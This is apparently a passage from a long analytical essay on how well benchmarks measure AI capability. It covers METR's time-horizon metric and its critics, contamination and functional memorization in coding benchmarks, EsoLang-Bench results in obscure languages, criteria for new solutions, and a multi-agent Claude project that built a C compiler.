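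Measuring difficulty in hours puts Shannon's problem, which needed a new idea, on the same scale as Amundsen's, which took mostly endurance and seamanship. This would matter less if METR's test set contained many problems like Shannon's, because a model that couldn't solve them would score badly. Scholl also argues that the tasks are mostly very simple and that none of them require novel thinking.

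That may be too strong for the seven open-ended engineering problems, where a person can score higher by thinking of something clever. But METR's procedure favours tasks of a known kind. METR included a task only if at least one person had completed it, and it encouraged testers to give up on tasks they were unlikely to finish in a reasonable time. If a hired professional can finish a task in a day or two, known methods are almost certainly enough for it. A problem that no expert who tried it could solve would have no human completion time, so METR could not include it.

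Third, automatic scoring requires somebody to know in advance exactly what a right answer looks like. Many important problems don't meet this requirement, and Scholl suspects that those that do tend to be easier, because their solutions lie closer to existing knowledge. Famous open problems in mathematics are an acknowledged exception. Developers can also train models on tasks that a program can score. Benchmarks would then consist of tasks at which models are unusually good, and would overstate what the models can do elsewhere.

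In its January note, METR largely agrees about training. It says that to write graded tasks that don't overestimate real-world performance, it would have to make more realistic training environments than the AI companies do, which it considers hard.

### The trend as an observation

The main defence in the discussion under Scholl's post was that the time horizon is an empirical finding and needs no theory of difficulty behind it. The commenter who argued this, apparently not one of the paper's authors, compared the time horizon to scaling laws, which describe how a language model's prediction errors fall regularly as developers use more data and computing power. Nobody could have deduced from first principles that fewer prediction errors would make models better at such a wide range of tasks, but they did. The time horizon might be similarly useful, even if an hour of Shannon's work and an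 hour of Amundsen's have nothing in common.

Scholl accepts that a measure can predict well without making much conceptual sense, but considers the evidence weak that this one predicts the abilities people worry about. On this view, the trend may well continue for ordinary software tasks without indicating when AI will be able to invent new science. Both sides can be right, because they are talking about different predictions.

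In another exchange, Scholl argued that a good measure of AI ability should help to describe differences between humans, and that it is hard to see how a long time horizon could explain Isaac Newton's achievements. A commenter replied that people and AI systems may have different limits. Working memory accounts for much of the variation in human ability, but it might account for almost none among aliens with vastly larger memories. This is a fair answer to Scholl's objection, but it also weakens the case for measuring difficulty in human hours, since different tasks may be hard for a machine with different limits, such as a pocket calculator.

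A co-author of the paper joined the thread to correct Scholl's description of its checks on real-world relevance, which Scholl had remembered as mostly about whether brute force could solve a task. Scholl conceded the error but still thought the checks were narrow. The most relevant check gives a task one point for each of 16 "messiness" factors present, which are ways real work tends to be harder than a benchmark. The factors include whether a task involves a novel situation, limits a resource, requires real-time coordination, or comes from a real-world setting.

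Kwa and colleagues found that, for each point of messiness, agents' success rates were about 8 percentage points lower than the length of the tasks would suggest. However, improvement over time was similar on messier and cleaner tasks. On tasks under an hour, success rates rose by about 40 percentage points in both the messier and cleaner halves.

This is good evidence about mildly messy tasks. The average task scored 3.2 out of 16 and none scored above 8, whereas writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15 by the study's own estimate. Nobody knows whether the trend holds for tasks that messy. Scholl also asked why the factors should represent real problems when they leave out the need for novel thoughts. The factor for novel situations comes close, but a familiar method may still work in an unfamiliar situation.

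### Whose hours, and for what work

The time a task takes also depends on who does it. Kwa and colleagues took five real issues from one of METR's own code repositories and found that outside contractors needed 5 to 18 times as long to fix them as the people who maintained the code. The AI agents' results fitted the contractors' times. An issue that takes a maintainer 20 minutes could therefore be counted as a task of 100 minutes to six hours if a contractor is timed instead. Contractors spend much of their time learning what the maintainer already knows, so a horizon in contractor hours partly measures how quickly an agent learns unfamiliar code.

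Horizons also differ widely between kinds of work. According to the January note, horizons for mathematics were fairly similar to those for software, but horizons for using a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because the models perceived the screen poorly. The note puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for physically making coffee at only about two minutes. People need no new ideas to click through menus or make coffee. A short horizon may therefore reflect only poor visual perception or the lack of a body, and a long horizon in software doesn't always carry over to other work.

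Even within programming, a plausible stand-in for hours can fail to predict a model's success. On SWE-Lancer, an OpenAI benchmark of paid freelance programming jobs, OpenAI found that a job's price did not correlate with a model's success rate, even though one would expect higher-paying jobs to take longer and models to fail more of them. According to the January note, the reason is still unclear. Perhaps clients pay for urgency or for a bug that is hard to track down, so that price is a poor measure of hours. Or perhaps hours matter less to a model than METR's own tasks suggest.

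More direct evidence comes from *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026), a statistical study of 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. In METR's formula, difficulty for an AI system is assumed to rise in a straight line with the logarithm of human time. Fithian dropped this assumption and estimated the shape from the data. The result is close to a straight line for most task lengths but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. In that range, a task that takes a person ten times as long is hardly any more difficult for an AI system. Raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases and look equally large on METR's chart.

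### Passing the tests and finishing the job

In 2025, METR compared automatic scoring with manual review of the same work. Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real tasks from large open-source software projects, and about 38% of its attempts passed tests written by the projects' developers. METR staff read the code and judged that none of it was ready to use. Even the attempts that passed typically lacked tests or documentation of their own, or fell short of the project's standards for code quality. Fixing a passing attempt would have taken a person 20 to 30 minutes on average, around a third of the time an experienced developer took to do the whole task.

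The sample is small and the model is old, so the exact figures are weak evidence about the models of late 2026. But the comparison shows that a horizon based on automatic scoring measures the length of tasks an agent can do well enough to pass the tests. The horizon for work that a colleague would accept unchanged may be much shorter.

Company data from late 2026 support the same conclusion. Naam estimates that, at an 80% success rate, the horizons implied by METR's chart are 33 times as long as OpenAI's own figures for internal work suggest, and 41 times as long as Google's. The size of the gap is uncertain because Naam inferred the METR horizons from the models' scores on other benchmarks, and the companies' tasks differ in kind from METR's. Still, measurement error is unlikely to explain all of such a large gap.

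### A constant rate of failure

The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple model of METR's data in *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025). Suppose that a task consists of many minutes of human work, and that in each of these minutes the agent has the same small chance of making a mistake that ruins the result. Its chance of success then falls in the way that a radioactive substance decays:

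$$P(\text{success}) = 2^{-t/h}$$

An agent with a two-hour horizon succeeds on half of two-hour tasks, a quarter of four-hour tasks and a sixteenth of eight-hour tasks. These rates follow the formula $p^n$ from the previous section, with human time in place of the number of steps.

The model predicts the horizon at every other success rate from a single number, $h$. The 80% horizon should be about 0.32 times the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon about one seventieth of it. If this holds for a system with a 50% horizon of 27 hours, its 80% horizon is under 9 hours and its 99% horizon is only about 23 minutes.

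Ord's model fits the early data reasonably well but not exactly. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it predicts an 80% horizon of 19 minutes, while METR reported 15. Across all the AI models in the paper, the 80% horizons were roughly five times shorter than the 50% ones, whereas Ord's model predicts that they would be three times shorter. But this is a weak test, because METR derives both horizons from the same fitted curve, and the January note warns that they are not fully independent estimates. METR's data also cannot test the prediction for the 99% horizon. The note estimates that this would take about 300 highly diverse tasks of each length, almost all free of faults.

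Tasks much longer than the horizon would be a better test. For the invented system in the table above, METR's curve gives a 9% chance of success on a 16-hour task, and Ord's gives about 0.4%. An agent that notices and repairs its mistakes should do better on long tasks than Ord's formula predicts. Ord observed that the people in METR's data seemed to do better than a constant failure rate would predict, perhaps because they were better at recovering from earlier errors.

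If the model does fit long tasks, a long task is no harder per minute than a short one and only has more chances for a mistake. The horizon's rise from one hour to 27 would then require only that the failure rate per minute fall by a factor of 27, and the horizon would measure reliability in laborious work.

A good fit wouldn't prove this, though, because the curve shows only averages. Suppose a system succeeds on 45% of attempts at eight-hour tasks. It might have a 45% chance on each task, or it might succeed 90% of the time on half the tasks and never on the other half, because those require an ability it lacks. Both cases give the same point on the chart, and only repeated attempts at the same task can distinguish them.

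In the March 2025 paper, Kwa and colleagues calculated how much better or worse each model did on each task than the task's length predicted. The average correlation of these differences between models was 0.40, so models tended to do unexpectedly well or badly on the same tasks. Tasks of equal length must therefore differ in difficulty for AI systems in general. Some may require ideas that the models lack, but messiness, unfamiliar software or a faulty test could also be the reason.

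### The evidence in a long horizon

A rising horizon most clearly shows that agents have become better at staying on track during long tasks. When Kwa and colleagues sorted failed attempts by cause, 12 of 31 failures by an early GPT-4 model came from repeating an action that had already failed. Only 2 of 32 failures by the later model o1 had this cause, although its failures were on harder tasks.

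Success on long tasks is some indirect evidence that an AI agent has more than persistence. Three or four days of skilled programming usually include a few small problems with no standard solution, and longer projects include more. An agent that could never solve such a problem would probably start to fail once tasks reached a certain length, and METR's data show no such limit up to 27 hours. This suggests that current models can handle the minor surprises of expert work, but it is much weaker evidence that they can solve problems on which experts have been stuck for years.

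A 50% horizon is also a poor reason to hand agents all work below it, because an agent fails half the time at tasks of that length. According to the January note, some tasks are only worth automating at a success rate of 98% or more. The figure also doesn't mean that an agent can work alone for that many hours, since agents usually finish much faster than people. METR's update also includes tasks that depend on judgement, and Newsroom America reports weaker results on these than on coding.

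People often draw the largest conclusions from extending the trend line. In their March 2025 paper, Kwa and colleagues forecast that models would reach a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, between late 2028 and early 2031. If the horizon starts at 27 hours and doubles every 3.6 months, models would reach 167 hours in the second half of 2027. Kwa and colleagues chose this threshold partly because the AI researcher Richard Ngo had argued that an AI would make novel scientific discoveries if it could outperform most knowledgeable people on any task they were given a month to do. But Ngo's argument is about all tasks, while the paper's forecast covers only software and research tasks, according to a footnote. A system could reach 167 hours on METR's chart by doing a month of known work with very few mistakes.

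Kwa and colleagues note that if an AI system could complete every task that human experts can, at a given success rate, its time horizon at that rate would be infinite. But a problem that nobody has solved has no human completion time, so it can't be included in the measure, and a system with an infinite horizon could still fail at it.

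## Familiar and unfamiliar programming tasks

How long a task takes a person also doesn't show how familiar it is to an AI system. A programmer might spend a day writing code to read a common file format, while a language model's training data probably contains dozens of programs that do exactly that. A task is more familiar the more closely it resembles examples in the system's training data. The data may contain the exact question and answer, a different program that does the same thing, or only the general method. The less similar the closest example is, the more the system has to work out for itself.

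### Why language models know software so well

People publish a lot of code. In *EsoLang-Bench*, Sharma and Chopra (2026) counted 684,596 projects tagged Python and 648,084 tagged JavaScript on the code-sharing site GitHub. Tagging is optional, so the true numbers are higher.

Programmers also keep facing the same problems. Thousands of companies need login pages and database queries, and they mostly build them with the same popular libraries. Even an original program usually consists of parts that many people have written before.

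Automatic checking adds to this familiarity, because it lets developers train models on huge numbers of coding problems. Outsiders can't see those problems, so a task that is rare on the internet may be common in a company's private training exercises.

Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026), in *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, point out that companies often use in-house languages, private configuration formats and internal tools that hardly appear in public code. An agent that does well on popular Python projects may do much worse with these, and most benchmarks wouldn't show it.

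### A forecast from the time of GPT-4

When GPT-4 was a leading model and Copilot was the best-known coding assistant, an online commenter argued that these tools succeeded because most coding tasks resemble something on the internet. The commenter said that a person who had read every open-source program could do what Copilot did without thinking very hard.

The commenter contrasted this with their own work on a new kind of lidar, a device that measures distance with a laser. After a month or two of puzzling over it, they had developed concepts specific to the device. If a colleague suggested a weaker laser, the commenter could immediately list the consequences, even if they had never considered the question before. Nothing similar existed online, so there was nothing to recall. They concluded that language models would never do a month of original lidar research, or programming tasks that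 would take even a very well-read person weeks of puzzling. They did expect models to summarise a 10,000-page book fairly soon, although that would also take a person about a month, so they didn't see length alone as the obstacle.

By late 2026, the part of the forecast about future models looks wrong. Claude Fable 5.2 solved two open problems in theoretical physics, which is original research, and the commenter expected language models to fail at that even sooner than at unusual programming. Some of the other obvious counterevidence is weak, because METR's 27-hour horizon is well short of several weeks and Claude Opus 4.7 had probably seen the original version of the large toolkit it rebuilt.

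A defender could reply that the commenter allowed for new algorithms, and that developers have since added large-scale reinforcement learning. That makes the forecast harder to score, but today's agents are still built around language models. The lidar example remains largely untested. A test close to that example would be to give an agent an unfamiliar device for several weeks, then check how well it understands the device.

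The commenter's explanation of why coding assistants succeed is a separate claim, and it could be right even though the forecast was too pessimistic.

### Contamination and SWE-bench

The simplest way familiarity can inflate a score is through contamination, where the training data contains test questions or their answers. Sharma and Chopra cite an experiment that compared models' accuracy on GSM8k, a popular set of school mathematics questions, with their accuracy on a fresh set that no model could have seen. Some models were up to 8% less accurate on the fresh questions, which is a real but fairly small effect.

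SWE-bench Verified is especially exposed to contamination. Its 500 tasks come from real bug reports in widely used Python projects, and both the reports and the original programmers' fixes are public. OpenAI found that the leading models it tested could reproduce the original fix, or exact details of the task description, for some tasks.

The faulty tests described earlier make this worse. OpenAI's audit implies that they affect at least about 16% of the benchmark. For example, a test may require a function name that isn't in the bug report. A competent programmer couldn't know the name, but a model trained on the original fix might reproduce it. A score well above 84% would therefore be a reason to suspect that the model has memorized some of the answers.

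One remedy is to use new problems. LiveCodeBench keeps collecting problems from programming contests and records their release dates, so testers can choose those released after a model's training. This prevents contamination, but the new problems may still be familiar because they may need the same methods as older ones.

### Functional memorization

Searching for copied text also misses a program that does the same thing in different code. Meeus, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models*, call this functional memorization. They take a function $x$ from the training data, give the model its opening line and some of the code before it, and let the model write its own version, $x^*$. Then they run both versions on $N$ inputs $I_1, \dots, I_N$ and calculate how often they behave identically:

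$$\mathrm{SIM}_{\text{func}}(x, x^*) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\left[\mathrm{Exec}(x, I_k) = \mathrm{Exec}(x^*, I_k)\right]$$

Here $\mathrm{Exec}(x, I_k)$ is everything that $x$ does on input $I_k$, including the values it returns and the files it writes. The symbol $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 for a match and 0 otherwise.

A function counts as functionally memorized if it meets three conditions:

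1. The two versions match on at least 80% of inputs.
2. Their text overlaps little, with a score below 0.75 on BLEU, a measure of shared word sequences.
3. A reference model, as similar as possible but without training on this data, fails to reach 80%.

The last condition is necessary because two good programmers who each write a function to average a list will write nearly the same code without copying. In one of the team's examples, the function contained fixed rules that nobody could guess from its opening line. The model's version had a text overlap of only 0.26 with the original but gave the same output on 80% of inputs, while the reference model's version never did.

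The team tested four open models in five programming languages, using only functions with meaningful logic, such as business rules. Between 0.3% and 3.4% of these functions were functionally memorized. Comparing text would have missed more than 90% of the functions flagged by running the code.

These rates are low, even though the code leading up to each function gave the models a strong cue. They don't support the idea that models write most of their code by disguised copying. But the models had only 7 to 32 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), and the 32-billion version of one model memorized 20–70% more than the 7-billion version, so the leading models may memorize more. The third condition also excludes anything the reference model had already learned elsewhere, so the figures leave out the most widely known code. Meeus and colleagues found that functional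 memorization was more common for functions with many similar variants in the training data, as one would expect for problems that programmers solve repeatedly.

### Familiar tasks with changed rules

Researchers can also look for memory by changing the rules of a familiar task while keeping the reasoning the same. A group at MIT did this in *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023). *A Survey of Reasoning with Foundation Models* (2023) writes such a task as a function

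$$f_w : X \to Y,$$

which leads from inputs $X$ to outputs $Y$ in a "world" $w$ that fixes the rules. The experimenter keeps the task and changes $w$. In addition, for example, $w$ might say whether numbers are in base ten or base nine. The sum of 35 and 46 is 81 in base ten. In base nine it is 82, because 5 and 6 make eleven, which is one nine and two left over.

The MIT group tested models including GPT-4, Claude and PaLM-2 on 11 tasks with changed rules, which they called counterfactual tasks. The models did substantially worse than under the usual rules. A separate check showed that GPT-4 usually understood what had changed, so misreading the instructions can't explain all of the drop. But in most cases the models still did better than chance. A model that could only recite base-ten sums would get most base-nine sums wrong, so the models must have had some ability that carried over to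 the new rules.

According to the survey, the models often relied on narrow procedures that didn't transfer easily between tasks. That was a reasonable reading in 2023, before reasoning models and capable agents arrived. But part of the drop in performance may have come from the extra work that unfamiliar tasks require, since most people are also slower and less accurate in base nine.

### EsoLang-Bench

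Sharma and Chopra applied the same idea to whole programming languages. They wrote 80 short problems in four tiers of 20. The easiest tier includes adding two numbers. The hardest includes the Josephus problem, which asks who survives when people in a circle are eliminated at regular intervals. Models had to solve each problem in five obscure languages that hardly anyone uses for real work:

| Language | What a program looks like | Tagged projects on GitHub | Best score |
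|---|---|---|---|
| Brainfuck | eight one-character commands acting on a row of numbers | 2,028 | 6.2% |
| Whitespace | only spaces, tabs and line breaks | 125 | 0% |
| Befunge-98 | a grid of characters that runs in four directions | 86 | 11.2% |
| Unlambda | functions applied to functions, without variables | 25 | 1.2% |
| Shakespeare | the script of a play | 11 | 2.5% |

All five languages are Turing-complete, so they can compute anything Python can. A solution counted only if it gave exactly the right output on all six tests.

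The five models were GPT-5.4, o4-mini, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3-235B and Kimi K2.5. With the simplest of five prompting methods, called zero-shot, the model received the language's documentation and the problem. The second method added three example programs. With the others, the model could revise its program up to five times, using the interpreter's output directly, comments from a second model acting as a critic, or a chain of planner, coder and critic. (An interpreter is the software that runs a program.)

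In Python and JavaScript, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved all 80 problems. In the obscure languages, the best result was 11.2%, which GPT-5.4 achieved in Befunge-98 with direct feedback from the interpreter. In the zero-shot and three-example tests, no model solved any problem above the easiest tier. Allowing eight attempts per problem instead of one made little difference.

Sharma and Chopra report that the example programs raised scores by 0.8 percentage points on average, but the scores in their results table give a gain of only about 0.25 points. Both figures are far smaller than the 89-point gap between Python and the best result in an obscure language. An ICLR abstract of *EsoLang-Bench* concludes that examples in a prompt mostly activate what a model learned in training and don't teach it anything new.

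In Brainfuck and Befunge-98, GPT-5.4 mostly wrote programs that the interpreter accepted, but many of them gave wrong answers. In Whitespace, every attempt failed before the program could run, often because the model had included visible characters, which the instructions forbade.

### Unfamiliar or just awkward

The obscure languages are also awkward by design, so the benchmark changes two things at once. Adding two numbers illustrates this. In Python it takes one line of about 36 characters:

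`print(sum(map(int,input().split())))`

Brainfuck has no variables and no numbers above 255. To move a value into the next cell, the program `[->+<]` repeatedly subtracts 1 from one cell and adds 1 to the other. Input arrives as character codes, so the program must convert 53 to the number 5. The sum of 100 and 200 doesn't fit in a cell, so a program that adds integers has to store each digit separately and carry between digits. It also has to keep track of minus signs. In the later study by Sharma, Thorat and Chopra, Claude Opus 4.6 first wrote 1,884 characters of Brainfuck by hand for this problem, and the program failed. The version that passed was 24,500 characters long.

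The formula $p^n$ from earlier gives a rough estimate of how much such length lowers the chance of a correct program. If a system gets each character right with probability 0.9999, a program of 36 characters is correct with probability 0.996 and one of 24,500 characters with probability 0.09. The real effect is smaller, partly because a shorter program would probably work. Still, a system could understand Brainfuck perfectly and do much worse in it than in Python.

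Sharma and Chopra answer a similar objection in an appendix. They argue that difficulty alone doesn't push the leading models down to single-digit scores. AI systems have solved olympiad problems and improved on long-standing mathematical results, and models do well in Rust, which is less common than Python. In a study they cite, models' performance declined gradually as mathematical expressions became more deeply nested.

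This shows that models can solve hard problems in familiar notation, which few people would dispute. It doesn't show how they would do in a familiar notation as awkward as Brainfuck. Rust can't answer that question, because its designers meant it to be usable. Sharma and Chopra acknowledge that they haven't proved the cause, and say that researchers would need to invent a small language and vary how much of it a model sees in training to do so.

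The scores in the table don't follow rarity closely either. Befunge-98 has fewer tagged projects than Whitespace, but models did best in Befunge-98 and failed completely in Whitespace. The paper argues that the type of mistake depends on scarcity, but it puts Befunge-98 among the better-known languages and Whitespace among the rarest, the reverse of their order in its own project counts.

There is no human baseline to compare these results with. One of the authors solved most of the problems using only the documentation and an interpreter, which shows that those problems are solvable, but the authors say they make no claim about how a typical programmer would do. Many programmers would probably also score close to zero if they had to write Brainfuck without running it.

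In *In-Context Learning for Esoteric Programming Languages*, Wang, Amjith and colleagues (2025) tested models on four other languages: Minipy, Pyth, Rhokell and 0815. According to Sharma and Chopra, examples raised accuracy in Pyth from 16.7% to 30.8% because Pyth derives from Python and models could draw on what they knew. That is some evidence that familiarity matters. But most Pyth commands are single characters that replace much longer code, so programs in it are very short, and models having less to write could explain part of the difference.

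### Agents that write their own translators

The original tests gave models a prompt and at most a few rounds of feedback. In an early result for agents that could run code, reported on EsoLang-Bench's project page, OpenAI's Codex reached 13.8% in Brainfuck. In June 2026, Sharma, Thorat and Chopra published a much larger test of agents on the same 80 problems in four of the five languages, leaving out Unlambda because its interpreter was too slow. Agents could edit files, run programs as often as they liked and submit each problem up to three times. GPT-5.4 solved every problem in three of the languages and 79 of 80 in Brainfuck, an average of 99.7%.

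The same model had reached at most 11.2% in the earlier tests. Its training can't explain the difference, because it was the same both times. But the new prompts included a reference card with warnings about common mistakes, and agents could reuse code from earlier problems, so tools weren't the only change.

The agents' records show that the strongest ones often wrote Python programs to generate their Brainfuck and Befunge-98 code, a technique known as metaprogramming, without being told to. After its 1,884 characters of Brainfuck failed, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a small Python library that tracked which cell held which value and generated the commands for copying, adding and printing. It used this library for the rest of the session. Such a library removes much of the labour because the agent can work with names such as "carry" while Python counts the cells.

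When the researchers banned this technique and took away the tools for it, GPT-5.4 went from solving 79 Brainfuck problems to 29, and Opus 4.6 from 64 to 27. So the translators account for much of the success. But GPT-5.4's 29 problems are 36% of the total, far above the 6.2% it solved with prompts alone. Agents did about as well when they used JavaScript or Rust instead of Python, apart from a moderate drop for Opus 4.6 in Rust.

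Weaker agents' results showed more clearly that most of the difficulty lay in carrying out the strategy. As with the four hundred database queries discussed earlier, a hint was of little use. When the researchers explained the strategy in plain English, Claude Sonnet 4.6 still solved 12 Brainfuck problems, the same number as before. When they supplied working Python helper code but no solved problems, it solved 64. GPT-5.4 mini went from 5 to 8 with the advice and to 53 with the code, while Claude Haiku 4.5 barely improved with either.

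The same study compared six agents on familiar and unfamiliar code:

| Agent | SWE-bench Verified | LiveCodeBench | Four obscure languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 78.2% | 84.1% | 99.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 79.6% | 84.7% | 86.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79.2% | 82.1% | 66.3% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 73.0% | 81.5% | 32.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 73.3% | 41.2% | 24.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 76.8% | 83.9% | 11.3% |

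Two agents with nearly equal scores on familiar code can differ greatly in how well they adapt to unfamiliar code. Kimi K2.5 is 1.4 points behind GPT-5.4 on SWE-bench Verified but 88 points behind in the obscure languages. Faulty tests may compress the SWE-bench scores by making high scores hard to reach, but the two agents also score almost the same on LiveCodeBench. The agents ran in different software, but this probably matters little, because when the researchers moved the two strongest agents into the software that Kimi used, neither lost more than two problems out of 80 in either language tested.

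GPT-5.4's success looks like general reasoning because the agent found a way to make work in a language with strange rules manageable. But it did so by turning the unfamiliar task into a familiar one, and writing programs that write other programs is a well-known technique with many public examples. Both descriptions are accurate. People also deal with unfamiliar problems by relating them to something they know, and the agent still had to learn the new language's rules well enough for its translator to work.

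Tests in these four languages can't show much about newer models, because GPT-5.4's scores leave almost no room for improvement. Sharma and Chopra planned to add at least 40 unpublished problems every six months, starting in November 2026, and possibly more languages.

### What a lower score proves

If a model solves every problem in Python but hardly any of the same problems in Befunge-98, its Python score doesn't measure an ability to solve such problems regardless of language. A company with an in-house language would be unwise to rely on that score.

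The drop doesn't prove that the model's Python solutions came from memory. A poet who writes original poems in English could still fail to write a good one in Finnish after reading a Finnish grammar. Showing that a model recites requires more direct evidence, such as a reproduced bug fix or a function with arbitrary rules that the model could only have learned from the original code.

The drop also doesn't prove that unfamiliarity was the cause if the new version takes more work. To isolate the effect of unfamiliarity, an experiment has to keep the amount of work about the same, which EsoLang-Bench doesn't do. The result applies only to the system tested. GPT-5.4 with a prompt and GPT-5.4 with tools count as different systems, and a conclusion about one was badly wrong about the other.

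A score that stays high on unfamiliar versions of a task is good evidence that a system can do more than recall, because the necessary programs are so rare in public code. It is much weaker evidence that the system can find new ideas. The agents tested on EsoLang-Bench had to learn new rules and do a lot of careful work, but all 80 problems have well-known solutions, which the same models wrote in Python without difficulty.

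## Impressive output and new solutions

Writing Brainfuck programs by first building a translator is impressive, but the finished programs only do things that programming textbooks explain. Even in much larger AI work, the amount of output doesn't show whether it contains new ideas, because a system can produce a hundred thousand lines of working code without one, and a new solution to an old problem may fit in one sentence.

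### Large, correct, useful and new

Praise for AI work often fails to distinguish whether a result is large, correct, useful or new. None of these properties guarantees any of the others. A telephone directory is large, correct and useful, but compiling one doesn't require discovering anything. A table of the products of every pair of seven-digit numbers would be far larger and just as correct, but almost useless. The cold fusion claims of 1989 were new but, as far as anyone can tell, wrong.

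Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists two achievements that differ in this way. In 30 hours, the model formalized the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which means rewriting it so that a computer can check every step. This work is enormous, correct and useful, but the proof itself dates from the 1990s. The model also solved the two open physics problems mentioned earlier, whose answers were unknown.

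A program's size used to be reasonable evidence of its quality, because few people will spend two years on something pointless. It is much weaker evidence now that agents can write a large program in days. Tests can still show that a result is correct, and people's use of it shows that it is useful. But nobody can tell whether it is new by examining the result alone, because that depends on what people had already produced. A mathematician may check every line of a proof and later learn that someone else published it decades earlier.

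### Boden's distinctions

Margaret Boden, a cognitive scientist who wrote about creativity, distinguished two senses of "new". An idea is new to its maker if that person has never had it before, and new to history if nobody has. If a child notices without help that two odd numbers always add up to an even one, the idea is new to the child, though people have known it since antiquity.

A solution that is new to a system is evidence of the system's abilities, even if someone published it long ago. But outsiders rarely know what the training data contained, so they can seldom confirm that a solution was new to the system. A solution that is new to history is very unlikely to have been in the data, so it is better evidence, and it also adds to knowledge.

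Boden also described three ways of arriving at a new idea, which Franceschelli and Musolesi apply to language models in *On the Creativity of AI Agents*. All three depend on a conceptual space, the range of ideas that the rules of a field allow. Combining means joining familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way, as Descartes did with algebra and geometry. Exploring means finding something new within the existing rules, such as another theorem about triangles in Euclid's geometry. Transforming means changing the rules so that previously inconceivable ideas become possible. Mathematicians did this in the nineteenth century when they dropped Euclid's assumption about parallel lines and obtained new geometries.

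These categories overlap. Descartes combined two known subjects, but the result changed what mathematicians could ask about curves, so his work could also count as a transformation. The categories are more useful for describing a new idea than for deciding whether an idea is new.

Franceschelli and Musolesi add that a product can be more or less creative than the steps used to make it. A chef may invent a new way to cut carrots that makes no difference to the stew. Similarly, a program could be conventional apart from one ingenious routine, or original even though all its parts are standard.

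### A working test

A new solution is one that was not on record and does not follow by routine use of known methods. In practice, a claim to have found one has to meet four conditions:

1. The result solves the problem, as a proof, a test or an experiment confirms.
2. Specialists who look for an earlier version, including one in different terminology, find none.
3. A competent person applying known methods in the usual way would not have reached it at a feasible cost.
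4. The system that gets the credit supplied the new part, and did not leave someone else to pick it out from a heap of wrong answers.

Patent law has similar requirements. Franceschelli and Musolesi note that an invention usually has to be useful, previously undisclosed, and not obvious to someone ordinarily skilled in the field. The third condition above serves the same purpose as patent law's rule against obvious inventions. Without it, the product of two random fifty-digit numbers would count as a new solution, since almost certainly nobody has written it down.

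The test applies to solutions, not tasks. A surprising short proof of an old theorem can therefore pass, while the answer to a neglected problem can fail if the standard method would have produced it.

The search for earlier versions of an idea is often the weak point. One example in the 2025 discussion that Demski opened was an AI system that gave a research team five hypotheses, one of which matched a result the team had verified but not yet published. The match was weaker evidence of an original idea than it first seemed. Another participant reported that the team had already published a related finding and given it to the system. The system therefore started much closer to the result, though reaching it may still have taken some reasoning.

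### A C compiler for $20,000

In early 2026, Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, had a team of 16 Claude Opus 4.6 agents write a compiler for the language C. A compiler translates the code people write into instructions that a processor can carry out. Carlini reports in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* that the work took two weeks and cost just under $20,000.

Each agent worked in a loop. It chose a task, claimed it by writing a small text file in a shared folder, wrote the code, merged it with the other agents' changes and started again in a fresh session. No agent was in charge, and each usually took the next most obvious problem. Agents relied on written notes to learn what earlier sessions had done.

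After nearly 2,000 sessions, the agents had written a compiler of about 100,000 lines. It could build a working Linux 6.9 for three families of processors, as well as several databases, the video software FFmpeg and the game Doom. It passed 99% of the tests in most compiler test suites. The agents generated 140 million tokens, or about 1,400 for every line in the finished program. A line of code is usually a few dozen tokens at most, so the great majority of the output must have been reasoning, commands and code that the agents later replaced.

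The compiler also had serious weaknesses:

- On ordinary PC processors, Linux starts in an old 16-bit mode. The agents' code for this stage took up more than 60 kilobytes, and Linux allows 32, so the compiler hands the job to GCC, an established compiler.
- The agents' assembler and linker, which turn a compiler's output into a program that can run, were still faulty. Carlini's demonstration used GCC's.
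- The compiled programs run less efficiently than those GCC produces with all its optimizations switched off.
- By the end, new features and repairs frequently broke things that had worked before. Carlini tried hard to remove several of the limitations and only partly succeeded.

### What the agents started with

C is more than fifty years old, and how a C program should behave was settled long before the project began. Carlini asked for compatibility with GCC and specified parts of the design, including a standard internal format for programs that makes them easier to optimize. He left the details to the agents.

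Carlini spent most of his own effort on the tests and the agents' environment. He collected good compiler test suites, watched for recurring mistakes and wrote new tests to catch them. He considered this essential because agents will solve the wrong problem if the tests are flawed.

GCC also served as a reference when the agents got stuck on Linux. Building Linux was one huge task, so all 16 agents ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's work. Carlini solved this by compiling most of the files with GCC and only a random selection with the new compiler. If the resulting system worked, the problem was in the other files. If it failed, recompiling some of the selected files with GCC narrowed down which ones were responsible. If each build halves the number of possible files, ten builds are enough to find a single miscompiled file among 1,024. This let the agents work on different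 bugs at the same time, though they needed another technique for pairs of files that failed only when compiled together.

Finally, the model had learned from existing compilers. Carlini calls the project a clean-room implementation because the agents had no internet access, but the term usually also requires that the programmers have never studied the original code. Chris Lattner, who created the widely used compiler framework LLVM, examined the project's files and history. In *The Claude C Compiler*, Lattner (2026) concludes that the training data clearly included LLVM and GCC, and that Claude effectively translated large parts of them into the language Rust. Some of the internal instructions even have LLVM's names. Lattner doesn't object, since he learned from GCC himself when he built a C compiler.

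### The compiler under the test

Lattner describes the compiler as a competent textbook implementation, the kind a strong team of undergraduates might build early in a project. He writes, "I see nothing novel in this implementation." By the working test, the compiler mostly meets the correctness condition but clearly fails the one about routine methods. Although nobody had written this exact program before, compiler engineers know how to write one like it.

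Lattner was judging the architecture, so he could have missed a clever trick somewhere in the 100,000 lines of code. Such a trick would have made little difference to the whole.

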